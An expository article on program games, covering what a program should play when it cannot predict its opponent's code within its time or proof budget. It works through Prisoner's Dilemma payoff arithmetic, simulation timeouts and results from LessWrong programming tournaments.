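# What a program should do when it cannot predict its opponent: default actions in program games

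## Programs that read each other, and the moment they run out of time

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses an action on the player's behalf. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mainly because programs that can read each other can reach cooperative outcomes that the standard analysis rules out for players who choose in private. To cooperate safely, though, a program usually has to predict what the other one will do, and it may fail to do so. If a simulation runs past its time limit or a search for a proof finds none, the program still has to act, and the action it plays is called its default action.

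### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the work on program games uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it out on a couple of their colleagues in early 1950. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). A player who defects on a cooperator gets T, two cooperators get R each, two defectors get P each, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets S. Any numbers with T > R > P > S will do. With T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, the values in every example that follows, the payoffs are these (the row player's comes first):

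| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The table above can be read as a game in which a player who cooperates lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a conversation with Filan, the game theorist Oesterheld describes nearly the same game, in which each player can raise either their own payoff by 1 or the other's by 3. Every payoff in his version is 1 higher than in the table.

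The players meet once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the other player defects, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, which means that it strictly dominates cooperating. To reach this conclusion, a player needs to know only their own payoffs and need not believe that the other player is rational. Yet two players who both defect get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

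### Choosing a program instead of an action

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. The notation run(A, B) means the action that program A outputs when given B's source code. If one player submits A and the other submits B, the first plays run(A, B), the second plays run(B, A), and the table gives the payoffs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of a program as a move in a larger game with its own Nash equilibria. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

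Mutual defection remains an equilibrium outcome after the change. Two programs that ignore their input and always defect form a program equilibrium, because neither player can change the opponent's action by submitting a different program, and the best reply to certain defection is to defect.

But there are also new equilibria. Tennenholtz's first example is a program that compares the two source files, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they differ. Later authors named it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the deviator gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Both are less than 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation. This is consistent with the dominance argument, which compares two actions while holding the other player's action fixed. In a program game, a player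 who switches programs may change the other player's action too.

It is fair to ask how a program can carry its own text for comparison, since the copy would seem to need a further copy inside it. Some programming languages simply supply the text. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that a program can also manage without such help. It consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks, and the instructions amount to "check that the opponent's text opens with the quoted passage and then repeats it in quotation marks". The BASIC version in Howard's appendix takes 37 lines. Howard then imagined a tournament between five copies of this program and five programs that always defect, each meeting every other once. At the payoffs above, a self-recognising program collects 2 from each of its four twins and 0 from each defector, for a total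 of 8, while a defector finishes with 0. (Howard's own payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and gave 13 against 9.)

Several people invented the idea independently. Just before the paper went to print, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) add a 1998 treatment by Ariel Rubinstein. Tennenholtz named the equilibrium and proved that programs of this kind can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to.

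CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares only the text of programs. Howard noticed that adding a few spaces produces a second program that recognises itself equally well, but that the two versions defect on each other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, makes the same complaint about a stray comment, or about two players who write the same idea in C++ and in Python. In Oesterheld's example, one player writes "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" and the other writes "if they are equal, cooperate, else defect". In all these cases, both players defect and get 0. CliqueBot therefore works for players who can agree on a text beforehand, but such players have already solved much of their problem. Howard left open how to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without being easily exploited.

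### Predicting an opponent that is predicting you

The natural remedy is to judge an opponent by what it does. A conditional cooperator is a program whose author intends it to cooperate only with opponents that cooperate with it. Before acting, such a program has to determine what the opponent will play against it. Researchers have pursued two broad methods for doing this.

One way to predict an opponent is to run it. The program executes the opponent's code with its own source as the input, waits for the answer and copies it. This method is attractive because the program doesn't need to understand the code. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be hopeless, but running it is straightforward.

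The other method is for the program to search for a proof, in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers), that the opponent outputs C when it receives the program's source. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built programs like this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and these programs reach mutual cooperation without identical source code. This avoids the problem with CliqueBot, because an extra space changes a program's text but not what one can prove about its output.

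A different problem arises when the opponent uses the same method. If programs A and B each run the other, A starts B, which starts a copy of A, which starts a copy of B, and no copy ever reaches the line that outputs an action. Faster hardware does not help, because if each program ran the other step by step to the end, each would take more steps than the other, which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains the logical problem. If both players follow the rule "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the rules, and the rules do not determine which occurs. If one player copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of actions fits.

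Programs that search for proofs about each other face a similar circularity. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate and otherwise defects. Against a copy of itself, DUPOC cooperates only if it first finds a proof that DUPOC cooperates. A bounded version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that this search succeeds when the program can search through long enough proofs, though most people expect it to fail.

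### Budgets and defaults

Programs that read each other need some way to stop the regress, and the early papers chose different ones. Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always halt. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allowed any program but reduced a player's payoff with every step of computation, down to zero for a program that never stops. Howard used the simplest rule, requiring every program to answer within a fixed time or number of steps.

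Proof search also needs a limit because, without one, a program would search forever against some opponents. A program can check whether any text of up to k characters is a valid proof of the statement in question. If none is, there may be a longer proof or no proof at all, and no general procedure can determine which.

A program's budget is the limit on its running time, simulation depth or proof length. An opponent is undecided if the program fails to predict its action within that budget, in which case the program plays its default action. Whether an opponent is undecided depends on the program predicting it, since a program with a large budget can predict some opponents that a program with a small budget cannot.

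Every program with limited computing time has a default action, even if its author never chose one. Critch and colleagues observe that an agent that thinks for a while and reaches no conclusion still takes some action, even if it only delays further. More computing time does not remove the need for a default. Howard describes a hierarchy of programs that simulate their opponents for N steps, with ever larger values of N, and this hierarchy has no top because for any N, some opponent takes longer than N steps.

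A program with too small a budget can fail to predict an opponent that is neither complicated nor evasive. Critch and colleagues give the example of CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection"), the mirror image of DUPOC. It searches for a proof that the opponent will defect, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against a program that consists only of an instruction to defect, CUPOD with a budget of 10 characters finds no proof, because the proof takes more than 10 characters to write down. It therefore cooperates and gets −1, while the defector gets 3. With a budget of a billion characters (around 200,000 pages), CUPOD finds the proof and defects, and both get 0. Critch also gives the opposite case, in which a program that requires a proof of cooperation has too small a budget to find one, so it defects against an opponent that cooperates with everybody.

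### Nothing found is not defection found

When its search ends, a program may have a proof that the opponent cooperates, a proof that the opponent defects, or neither. Failing to prove cooperation does not prove defection, though informal talk about "cooperating only with cooperators" often treats the two as the same. In Critch's example, the opponent always cooperates, and the search fails because k is too small.

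Duclaux and colleagues distinguish a proof that the opponent defects from the absence of a proof that it cooperates. In a sound proof system, which proves only true statements, a proof of defection implies that no proof of cooperation exists, since one of the two would have to be false. The converse does not hold. They also distinguish both of these from a proof that the search itself fails, meaning a proof of the statement "there is no proof of cooperation with k characters or fewer". When a search has failed, such a proof always exists, because checking all texts up to a given length is a finite task. However, it may be longer than k characters, so a program with the same budget will not necessarily find it.

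If the proof system is sound, DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates, and that proof must be correct. Likewise, CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, because it defects only when it has a proof that the opponent defects. Soundness gives no guarantee about the default action a program takes when it has no proof.

In pseudocode, with k for the budget, a conditional cooperator looks like this:

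```
def play(opponent, k):
    forecast = predict(opponent, k)    # C, D or nothing
    if forecast == C: return C
    elif forecast == D: return D
    else:
        return DEFAULT                 # <-- the default line
```

The function `predict` may run the opponent or search for proofs. If its forecasts are reliable, every mistake the program makes comes from the last line. DUPOC and CUPOD are simpler, since each looks for only one kind of proof. DUPOC's default therefore covers both opponents that it might have proved to be defectors if it had tried and opponents about which it could have proved nothing.

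A program's last line can cooperate, defect, or randomize. CUPOD cooperates, giving the opponent what Critch and colleagues call "the benefit of the doubt". Howard (1988) chose defection against an opponent still running after N steps, though his wording, "it would (say) play D", is hardly an argument for it. A program that randomizes cooperates with some probability and otherwise defects. The ε-grounded FairBot in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) is similar, cooperating with a small probability ε before it simulates anything.

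The opponent's program can read the default line along with the rest of the code, and the opponent's author can write a program with that line in mind, including one that is deliberately hard to predict. The choice of default therefore affects what undecided opponents do as well as how the program answers them. If the default were private, choosing it would only be a bet on how many undecided opponents are really cooperators. An author can compare defaults by how much the program loses when the default is wrong, which other programs it can reach mutual cooperation with, and whether it is still worth submitting once the other player has chosen a best reply.

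## What false cooperation and false defection cost

When a program cannot predict its opponent, its default action can be wrong in two ways. False cooperation means cooperating with an opponent that defects. False defection means defecting against an opponent that cooperates, or against one that defects but would have cooperated if the program had. This last case is easy to overlook, but you can detect it by running the match twice, changing only the default, and comparing the opponent's actions.

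### Four kinds of undecided opponent

An opponent can answer each of the two possible defaults in two ways, so there are four kinds of opponent. They match the default, always cooperate, always defect, or do the opposite of the default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the same four types for a player who moves second in a Prisoner's Dilemma after seeing the first move. Let m, u, v and w be their respective shares among the opponents that a program fails to predict, which add up to 1. For simplicity, suppose that these opponents stay undecided whichever default the program has. In the table, the first payoff goes to the program's owner (the player who submitted it) and the second to the opponent.

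| Undecided opponent | Share | Default is C | Default is D | Owner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the default | m | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | R − P = 2 |
| Always cooperates | u | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | R − T = −1 |
| Always defects | v | −1, 3 | 0, 0 | S − P = −1 |
| Does the opposite | w | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | S − T = −4 |

False cooperation with an opponent that always defects lowers the owner's payoff by P − S, which is 1 here. CUPOD lost this much against the one-line defector when its budget was only 10 characters.

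False defection can even benefit the program's owner. If the opponent cooperates whatever the default is, defecting raises the owner's payoff by T − R = 1 and lowers the opponent's by R − S = 3. This is a mistake only if the program's author wanted to cooperate with cooperators, and some authors don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a program by the philosopher Peter Danielson that cooperates only if the other program's cooperation depends on its own, so it defects against unconditional cooperators and gets 3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes another, PrudentBot, whose main purpose is to defect against programs that cooperate unconditionally.

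Defecting against a matching opponent lowers both players' payoffs by R − P = 2. Both programs defect and both players get 0, exactly as they would if the opponent were a committed defector, so an author who judged a default only by its match results would miss this mistake. It is the only kind of false defection that lowers the owner's payoff.

If an opponent defects against a program that cooperates and cooperates with one that defects, either default is a mistake by the definitions above. The owner would much rather the program defect, since cooperating earns T − S = 4 less. DBot, which Duclaux and colleagues took from a 2013 online tournament, behaves this way towards unconditional programs. It defects if its opponent would cooperate with an unconditional defector and otherwise cooperates, so it defects against a program that always cooperates and cooperates with one that always defects.

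Only the first row of the table has a positive number in its last column, so a cooperative default can benefit its owner only against opponents that cooperate in response to it. The owner does better by defecting against opponents that would cooperate anyway.

### How many opponents have to match

The decision rule follows from the table by arithmetic. Cooperating by default earns (m + u)R + (v + w)S on average, and defecting by default earns (u + w)T + (m + v)P. Cooperating is better when the first sum is larger, which rearranges to

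m(R − P) > u(T − R) + v(P − S) + w(T − S).

With the standard payoffs, this condition is 2m > u + v + 4w. Because m, u, v and w sum to 1, it simplifies to m > 1/3 + w, so each opponent that does the opposite cancels out one that matches. If no opponent does the opposite, the condition is m > 1/3.

The one-third threshold can be derived more quickly using a method from a related game. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies a game in which each player reads the other's written strategy, then decides whether to share a sum of money or keep all of it. Two strategies in that game can be compared by weighing the loss from extra shares given against the gain from extra shares received. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 3 when its opponent cooperates. A cooperative default therefore loses 1 for every undecided opponent and gains 3 for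 each one it turns from defection to cooperation, so it breaks even when it turns one in three.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014), which tries to explain why people cooperate in laboratory games, proves what amounts to the same rule. A player who intends to cooperate believes that the other player will cooperate with probability β, and that the other would notice a switch to defection with probability α and then defect as well. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, cooperating is rational exactly when αβb ≥ c. The product αβ is m, the chance of meeting someone who cooperates with a cooperator and defects on a defector. The model leaves out opponents that do the opposite. With b = 3 and c = 1, m must again be at least a third. If α is 0, the other player never notices a switch, and the ordinary argument for defection applies.

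The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more general comparison. It weights R and S by the probabilities that the other player cooperates or defects given that one cooperates, and T and P by the corresponding probabilities given that one defects. Philosophers dispute whether a rational player should use these conditional probabilities when the two players merely think alike, because neither choice then causes the other. This dispute does not apply to a default line that the opponent reads, because changing that line can cause the opponent to act differently.

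Two populations of ten undecided opponents show how the rule works:

| | Match | Always cooperate | Always defect | Owner's total, default C | Owner's total, default D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 5 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Second population | 2 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 15 |

In the first population, a program that cooperates by default gets 2 from each of seven opponents and loses 1 to each of three, for a total of 11. If it defects by default, the five matching opponents also defect, and it gets 3 from each of the two unconditional cooperators, for a total of 6. Cooperating scores 5 more because half the opponents match, which is above the threshold. In the second population, cooperating by default again scores 11, but five of the seven opponents that cooperate would do so even if the program defected, so defecting scores 15.

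An author who counts only the undecided opponents that would cooperate with a cooperator cannot tell the two populations apart. Duclaux and colleagues propose a rule that relies on this count, for programs that have only a probabilistic belief about which opponent they face. Their version of DUPOC cooperates if the probability it assigns to opponents that provably cooperate with it reaches a threshold, which they call the caution parameter. Assuming that the program can prove what each opponent does, it would cooperate in both populations if the parameter is 0.7 or less and defect in both if it is higher. Either way, it picks the less profitable action in one of them.

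The threshold of 1/3 depends on these payoffs. With Howard's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it would be 1/2. Unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors count equally against a cooperative default because T − R and P − S both happen to be 1. If S were −3, each unconditional defector would count 3 against it instead, and defecting would be the better default in the first population, by 6 to 5.

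### Cooperating some of the time

An author who is unsure about the shares might be tempted to compromise and cooperate by default with some probability p. Suppose that a matching opponent answers in kind and cooperates with probability p, as it would if it simulated the default and copied the result. An opponent that does the opposite then cooperates with probability 1 − p. The owner pays 1 with probability p and receives 3 whenever the opponent cooperates, so the average payoff is

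3(u + w) + p[3(m − w) − 1].

This is a straight line in p. It slopes upward if m − w is above 1/3 and downward if m − w is below it, so the best choice is either always to cooperate or always to defect. At the threshold, every p earns the same. In the first population, a program that cooperates half the time earns 8.5 from the ten opponents, halfway between the 6 and 11 that the two pure defaults earn. Randomizing reduces the loss from choosing the wrong pure default, but it never earns more than the right one.

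The line is straight because R + P equals T + S in this game. With other payoffs, a matching opponent that makes its own independent random draw adds a term in p², and an intermediate value of p can then be best. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that when the average of T and S is greater than R, two players who randomize independently can both do better than by always cooperating. If T were 6, for instance, two players who each cooperated with probability 5/6 would average about 2.08 instead of 2. With the standard payoffs, the average of T and S is only 1, which is less than R.

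The argument also assumes that opponents respond in proportion to p. An opponent that cooperated fully with any program whose p was at least 0.6 would give the owner 2.4 at p = 0.6 and only 2 at p = 1. But such an opponent is not one of the four kinds, and an author has little reason to expect one unless other authors wrote their programs with randomized defaults in mind. Randomizing doesn't help if the shares of the four kinds are fixed, so it can help only by changing which programs other people submit. A hidden defector earns less from a default that cooperates only occasionally, and if the chance of cooperation is small enough, hiding is no longer worthwhile.

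### What the other player loses

So far only the owner's payoff has counted. The two players' payoffs add up to 4 when both cooperate, 2 when only one does, and 0 when neither does. False cooperation with a committed defector therefore raises the total from 0 to 2, because the defector gains 3 and the owner loses 1. Defecting lowers the total from 4 to 2 against an unconditional cooperator, and from 4 to 0 against an opponent that matches the program's action. Against an opponent that does the opposite, the total is 2 either way, and the default only determines who gets 3 and who gets −1.

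By this measure, the cooperative default is better unless every opponent does the opposite. In the second population, the owner gained 4 by defecting, while the ten opponents together lost 28. This result also depends on the payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, each additional cooperator raises the joint total when the average of T and S lies between P and R. That condition fails with T = 6, because one player defecting on a cooperator then produces a total of 5, while mutual cooperation produces only 4.

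Glass considers an author who cares about both quantities, giving weight λ to the joint total and 1 − λ to their own payoff. Cooperating with an opponent that will not reciprocate loses this author 1 and raises the total by 2, so it is worthwhile when 2λ > 1 − λ, that is, when λ > 1/3. With a smaller λ, the author may still choose the cooperative default if some opponents match. In the second population, where two in ten do, any λ above 1/7 is enough.

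The gap between private and joint losses also gives authors good reason to make their programs easy for others to read. If the other player's action is fixed, a player loses 1 by cooperating unnecessarily, but a player whose own cooperative program is mistaken for a defector loses 3. Glass makes the same observation about the sharing game, where a player loses about five times as much from being misread as from misjudging someone else. Making programs easier to read is one of several ways the shares can change.

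### When other authors can see the default

The decision rule treats m, u, v and w as fixed, but the other authors have payoffs of their own and can read the default, or at least guess it, before they submit their programs. In the first population, an opponent that matches a cooperative default earns 2. Its author could earn 3 by submitting a program that always defects, as long as that program is also too hard to predict. If two of the five such authors did this, three opponents would match, two would always cooperate and five would always defect. The cooperative default would then earn 5 and the defecting one 6, which would reverse the recommendation.

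There is also no reason for the departures to stop at two. The Stanford Encyclopedia analyses a game in which the first player chooses C or D and the second player chooses one of the four kinds of response. In its only Nash equilibrium, the first player defects and the second chooses "always defect". Matching earns the second player just as much against a defector, but it would give the first player a reason to cooperate. The second player would then do better to defect.

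*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) raised a similar objection to the philosopher David Gauthier's argument that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with others who have the same disposition. Franssen first strengthened the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, which is close to what false cooperation means here. He then argued that it works only for a single rational actor who joins a population of rule-followers. The 1/3 rule has the same limitation. It is sound advice for someone submitting a program to a population of finished programs, but much weaker if the other programmers are waiting to see that person's choice before they write theirs.

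In a program game, though, other authors can also try to control whether the default applies to their programs. Consider a conditional cooperator that cooperates with proven cooperators and defects against proven defectors. If its default is to cooperate, a predictable cooperator earns 2 and an unpredictable defector earns 3, so defectors have a reason to become unpredictable. If its default is to defect, an unpredictable opponent earns at most 0, so cooperators have a reason to become predictable. Both defaults therefore raise the share of defectors among unpredictable opponents. This increases false cooperation under a cooperative default, while under a defecting default it reduces false defections because fewer cooperators remain unpredictable.

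Critch and colleagues describe this second effect in their discussion of DUPOC. DUPOC rewards only legible cooperation, meaning cooperation it can verify within its budget, so an opponent made of "spaghetti code" gets nothing for cooperating. They list as an open problem whether a whole population would adapt to DUPOC in this way. The adaptation cannot be complete in any case, because some cooperators may be unable to make themselves verifiable. Defecting by default still harms those cooperators, and sometimes the defecting program's owner, as much as it would have without any adaptation.

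Glass tested how far adaptation undermines generosity, using a pool of nine strategies. A bloc of authors who cared only about total welfare all submitted the same strategy, and Glass computed which strategies the remaining authors would adopt in response. When the bloc shared with everyone unconditionally, some of the others switched to exploiting it. For blocs of between 5% and 50% of the population, unconditional sharing ranked eighth of the nine strategies in total welfare, ahead only of never sharing. The best results came from strategies that withheld from exploiters. The ranking might differ in another pool. A program with a cooperative default is also less generous than Glass's unconditional sharers, because it still defects against defectors it can identify, but this difference disappears if every defector can make itself unpredictable without any disadvantage.

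## Simulations that time out, and what the rules do with a program that never answers

A program that runs its opponent and copies the answer can avoid an endless regress by setting a time limit and playing its default when time runs out. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, an online essay on avoiding nested simulations, contains a short example called BudgetBot, which waits one second and then defects. When two programs of this kind meet, their time limits and defaults determine the result, which anyone can derive by tracking the elapsed time. The traces below were derived this way, not recorded from actual matches.

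### Two copiers on one clock

Suppose that every copy of the two programs, A and B, reads the same clock and that starting a simulation takes a thousandth of a second, which is negligible next to the time limits. The referee runs A with B's source code as input to find A's action, then runs B with A's source code to find B's.

Suppose both programs have a limit of one second. The referee starts A at time 0, A starts a copy of B at 0.001 seconds, that copy starts a copy of A at 0.002 seconds, and so on. Each copy waits for the one it started, so no answer gets back to A. At 1.000 seconds A reaches its limit and plays its default, just before the copy of B it started would have reached its own limit at 1.001 seconds. The same happens in B's run with the names exchanged, so when the limits are equal, each program plays its own default.

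If B has two seconds and A still has one, A's run does not change, and A plays its default at 1.000. B starts a copy of A at 0.001, and at 1.001 that copy reaches its limit and plays A's default. B has almost a second left, so it plays the same action and never reaches its own default line. A's default therefore decides both programs' actions, although only A failed to predict its opponent.

The table gives the outcome for every combination of defaults, with A's action and payoff first.

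| A's default | B's default | Equal limits | A's limit is shorter | B's limit is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |
| C | D | C, D (−1, 3) | C, C (2, 2) | D, D (0, 0) |
| D | C | D, C (3, −1) | D, D (0, 0) | C, C (2, 2) |
| D | D | D, D (0, 0) | D, D (0, 0) | D, D (0, 0) |

The limits matter only when the defaults differ. In that case, an author whose program cooperates by default gets 2 with the shorter limit, 0 with the longer one and −1 if the limits are equal. An author whose program defects by default gets 3 if the limits are equal, 2 with the longer limit and 0 with the shorter. So the cooperative author wants a shorter limit than the other's, while the other author wants the limits to be equal. If they could keep revising their limits after reading each other's code, they would never settle. Shortening the limit also reduces the range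 of opponents a program can predict, because a program that waits only a millisecond cannot predict any opponent that needs longer than that to answer.

The result for unequal limits assumes that simulation adds little overhead. Suppose that A's limit is 1 second, B's is 1.1 seconds, and starting a simulation takes 0.2 seconds. The copy of A inside B starts at 0.2 seconds and would play its default at 1.2, but B reaches its limit at 1.1. Both programs then play their own defaults, as if the limits were equal. In general, B receives A's default only if B's limit exceeds A's by more than the overhead, and with enough overhead B cannot predict even a one-line program. If programs count their own steps instead of reading a clock, and each program runs three times slower in simulation, B needs more than three times A's limit.

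A simulator that interprets its opponent's code itself can also show the simulated opponent a clock that runs ten times too fast, so that the simulated opponent gives up after a tenth of its real limit. An entrant raised this possibility before a 2013 tournament. If A does this to B and the limits are equal, the result is the same as if B's limit were shorter, and both programs play B's default.

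Real code can also handle nested time limits in the wrong order, as the software for a 2014 tournament did. An entrant wrote a test program that did the opposite of whatever it predicted and cooperated if its simulation timed out. It simulated a sample program that ran its own simulation and also cooperated on a timeout. Both limits were ten milliseconds, so the test program's limit, which started first, should have expired first and made it cooperate. Instead, the inner limit intercepted the outer one's signal. The sample program returned its default, cooperation, so the test program defected. It beat the sample program by 500 points to 0 over 100 rounds.

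### Counting depth instead of seconds

A programmer can limit how deeply simulations nest instead of using a clock. Each program receives a counter n. If n is 0, the program plays its default. Otherwise, it runs its opponent with the counter at n − 1 and copies its action. If A(n) and B(n) are the actions of programs A and B with the counter at n, then A(n) = B(n − 1) and B(n) = A(n − 1) for n > 0, and A(0) and B(0) are their defaults.

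With n = 3, for example, A(3) = B(2) = A(1) = B(0), so A plays B's default. With n = 4 the chain is one step longer and ends at A(0), so A plays its own. An even counter gives a program its own default, and an odd one gives it the opponent's. If A cooperates by default and B defects by default, this leads to four cases:

| A's counter | B's counter | A plays | B plays | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
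| Even | Even | C | D | −1, 3 |
| Odd | Odd | D | C | 3, −1 |
| Even | Odd | C | C | 2, 2 |
| Odd | Even | D | D | 0, 0 |

When both counters are odd, the program with the cooperative default defects and exploits the program with the defecting default. An author could move from one row to another by changing a counter from 4 to 3, without changing the default. There seems to be little reason to make so much depend on a counter's parity, but it does no harm if both programs have the same default, because then every chain ends in the same action.

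A comment under *A failed solution to open-source game theory* proposes something similar. Each program would get a stock of "gas" (a number of computing steps) and would hand part of it to the programs that it simulates. If each program keeps a fixed amount and passes on the rest, the stock works like a depth counter. The innermost copy runs out first and returns its default action up the chain, whereas on a common clock the outermost program reaches its limit first. Both programs have to respect the allowance, because the regress would return if each started every simulation with a fresh counter.

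### What a cooperative default buys, and its price

Every action in these tables is some copy's default, because copying can only pass on an action that one of the authors chose as a default. The rule "do what the other does" doesn't determine whether two programs cooperate or defect, so the result depends on their defaults. If both programs have the same default, they both play it, whatever their time limits and depths. Two BudgetBots get 0 each, but they would get 2 each if both authors changed the last line from D to C.

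Cooperating by default lets a defector get T = 3 by being slow. Suppose that a tournament allows each program ten seconds, and that A simulates its opponent for up to nine seconds and cooperates if the simulation hasn't finished. The opponent counts to a large number for nine and a half seconds and then defects. A's simulation times out, so A cooperates and gets −1, while the opponent gets 3. Raising A's limit does not solve the problem, because A must still stop simulating early enough to answer within ten seconds. The opponent can read the limit in A's code and finish between that limit and the ten-second deadline. If A defects by default instead, the slow defector gets 0, which it could also get without waiting.

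The defecting default produces a different mistake, which *A failed solution to open-source game theory* illustrates with a program called NiceProbeInspector. This program edits a copy of its opponent's code without running it, replacing every simulation of itself with the answer "cooperate", and cooperates if the edited program can no longer defect. BudgetBot passes this test because the edit removes the slow simulation, so it can no longer time out. In the real match, BudgetBot has to simulate NiceProbeInspector, and if that takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects against a program that is cooperating with it. BudgetBot then gets 3 and NiceProbeInspector gets −1, although nothing in BudgetBot's code is designed to exploit anyone.

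### When the program itself returns nothing

A default takes effect only if the program reaches the line that returns it. A program may instead run past the referee's time limit, crash, or return something that is not an action. BudgetBot would run out of time in a tournament that allowed only half a second, because its own limit is one second. In these cases the author's default has no effect, and the rules of the game must specify what each player gets.

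The obvious rule is to count a program that times out as defecting. A program whose author forgot to include a time limit then defects by default, and two copiers without limits get 0 each. If timing out counted as cooperation, the same two copiers would get 2 each, but a defector that answered just before the deadline would get 3 against either of them. Either rule sets the default action for every program that lacks one.

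### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the forum LessWrong in which programs written in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp, each played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other program. Each program had ten seconds to answer. Instead of using either rule, Mennen recorded anything except C or D as a third result, "Other". This covered programs that failed to halt or raised an error, and even a program that returned the word "Cooperate" instead of the symbol C.

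A program with the result "Other" received what it would have received for cooperating, while its opponent received what it would have received against a defector. With the standard payoffs, a silent program gets 2 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, and its opponent gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If both are silent, both get −1. Whatever the opponent does, a silent program gets exactly 1 less than it would by defecting, so nobody should want to submit a program that hangs. Nobody should want to make an opponent hang either, because they would get no more than if the opponent defected.

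This reasoning holds for a player who cares only about their own payoff, but a tournament ranks players against each other. Before the deadline, a participant pointed out that a defector does better in relative terms against an opponent that gives no answer than against another defector, because the silent opponent gets one point less. An entrant called Quinn acted on this by submitting a program that cooperated with unconditional cooperators and otherwise slept for nine seconds before defecting, so that any program that simulated it twice would exceed the ten-second limit. Quinn expected such programs to find out that it defected and defect in return, which would give both sides 1 point on Mennen's scale. If the opponent timed out instead, Quinn still got 1 point and the opponent got 0.

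The trick may have backfired at least once. Quinn explained under Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* that one program that timed out against Quinn's sleeper had cooperated with an entry that defected against everybody. If that program had finished, it might have cooperated with the sleeper too.

Mennen received 21 entries. The top three (39, 38 and 36 points) ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, with the winner biased towards defection. The result depended a good deal on luck, since three entries that played identically, always cooperating, scored 24, 28 and 26 points. A reader then ran the tournament another 100 times and published the average scores. Quinn's program, which had scored 33 in the official run, came first with 37.08, ahead of a timed simulator with 36.15 and the official winner with 34.95.

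Most of Quinn's success probably came from defecting in a field where many others cooperated or chose at random, so it does not show that stalling helps. Under Mennen's rules, an opponent's timeout never gave Quinn more points than a defection would have. The sleep could raise Quinn's score only if an opponent stopped its simulation in time and then cooperated by default.

The tournament provides little evidence about defaults. According to notes under Mennen's post, the four most elaborate entries ran their opponents in separate threads so they could stop the simulation after a set time. One of the four crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code. Another copied its opponent after some checks, and its author had expected many more copiers and much more mutual cooperation. There were too few programs of this kind to test what happens when they meet.

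One participant suggested changing the rules to give both players −1, less than any other result on Mennen's scale, whenever a program failed to answer. This would have removed Quinn's motive, since a program that made its opponent hang would get −1 too. But it would also have penalized a program that answered promptly and did nothing to slow its opponent down.

The 2014 tournament changed the rule, giving each program five seconds per round and counting a timeout as defection. Eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds and could run each other but not read each other's code, so it was not quite a program game. Several entrants also had to choose a default for simulations that did not finish. One program cooperated if its simulation took more than ten milliseconds, and another defected if its simulation did not terminate. The one that defected shared first place in 963 of 1,000 runs, while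 the one that cooperated survived the first elimination in 999 runs but never reached a final. The two programs differed in many other respects, so the default may have had little to do with their results. One of the two joint winners kept its own simulations short so that opponents simulating it would be less likely to time out.

### Disqualifying slow programs

Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* describes a much harsher rule. Isaac King ran this tournament for JavaScript programs on Manifold, a prediction-market site. The programs played matches of 1 to 100 games. If a program took more than one second over a move, it lost the entire tournament, and King removed it, reset all the scores and started again with the remaining programs.

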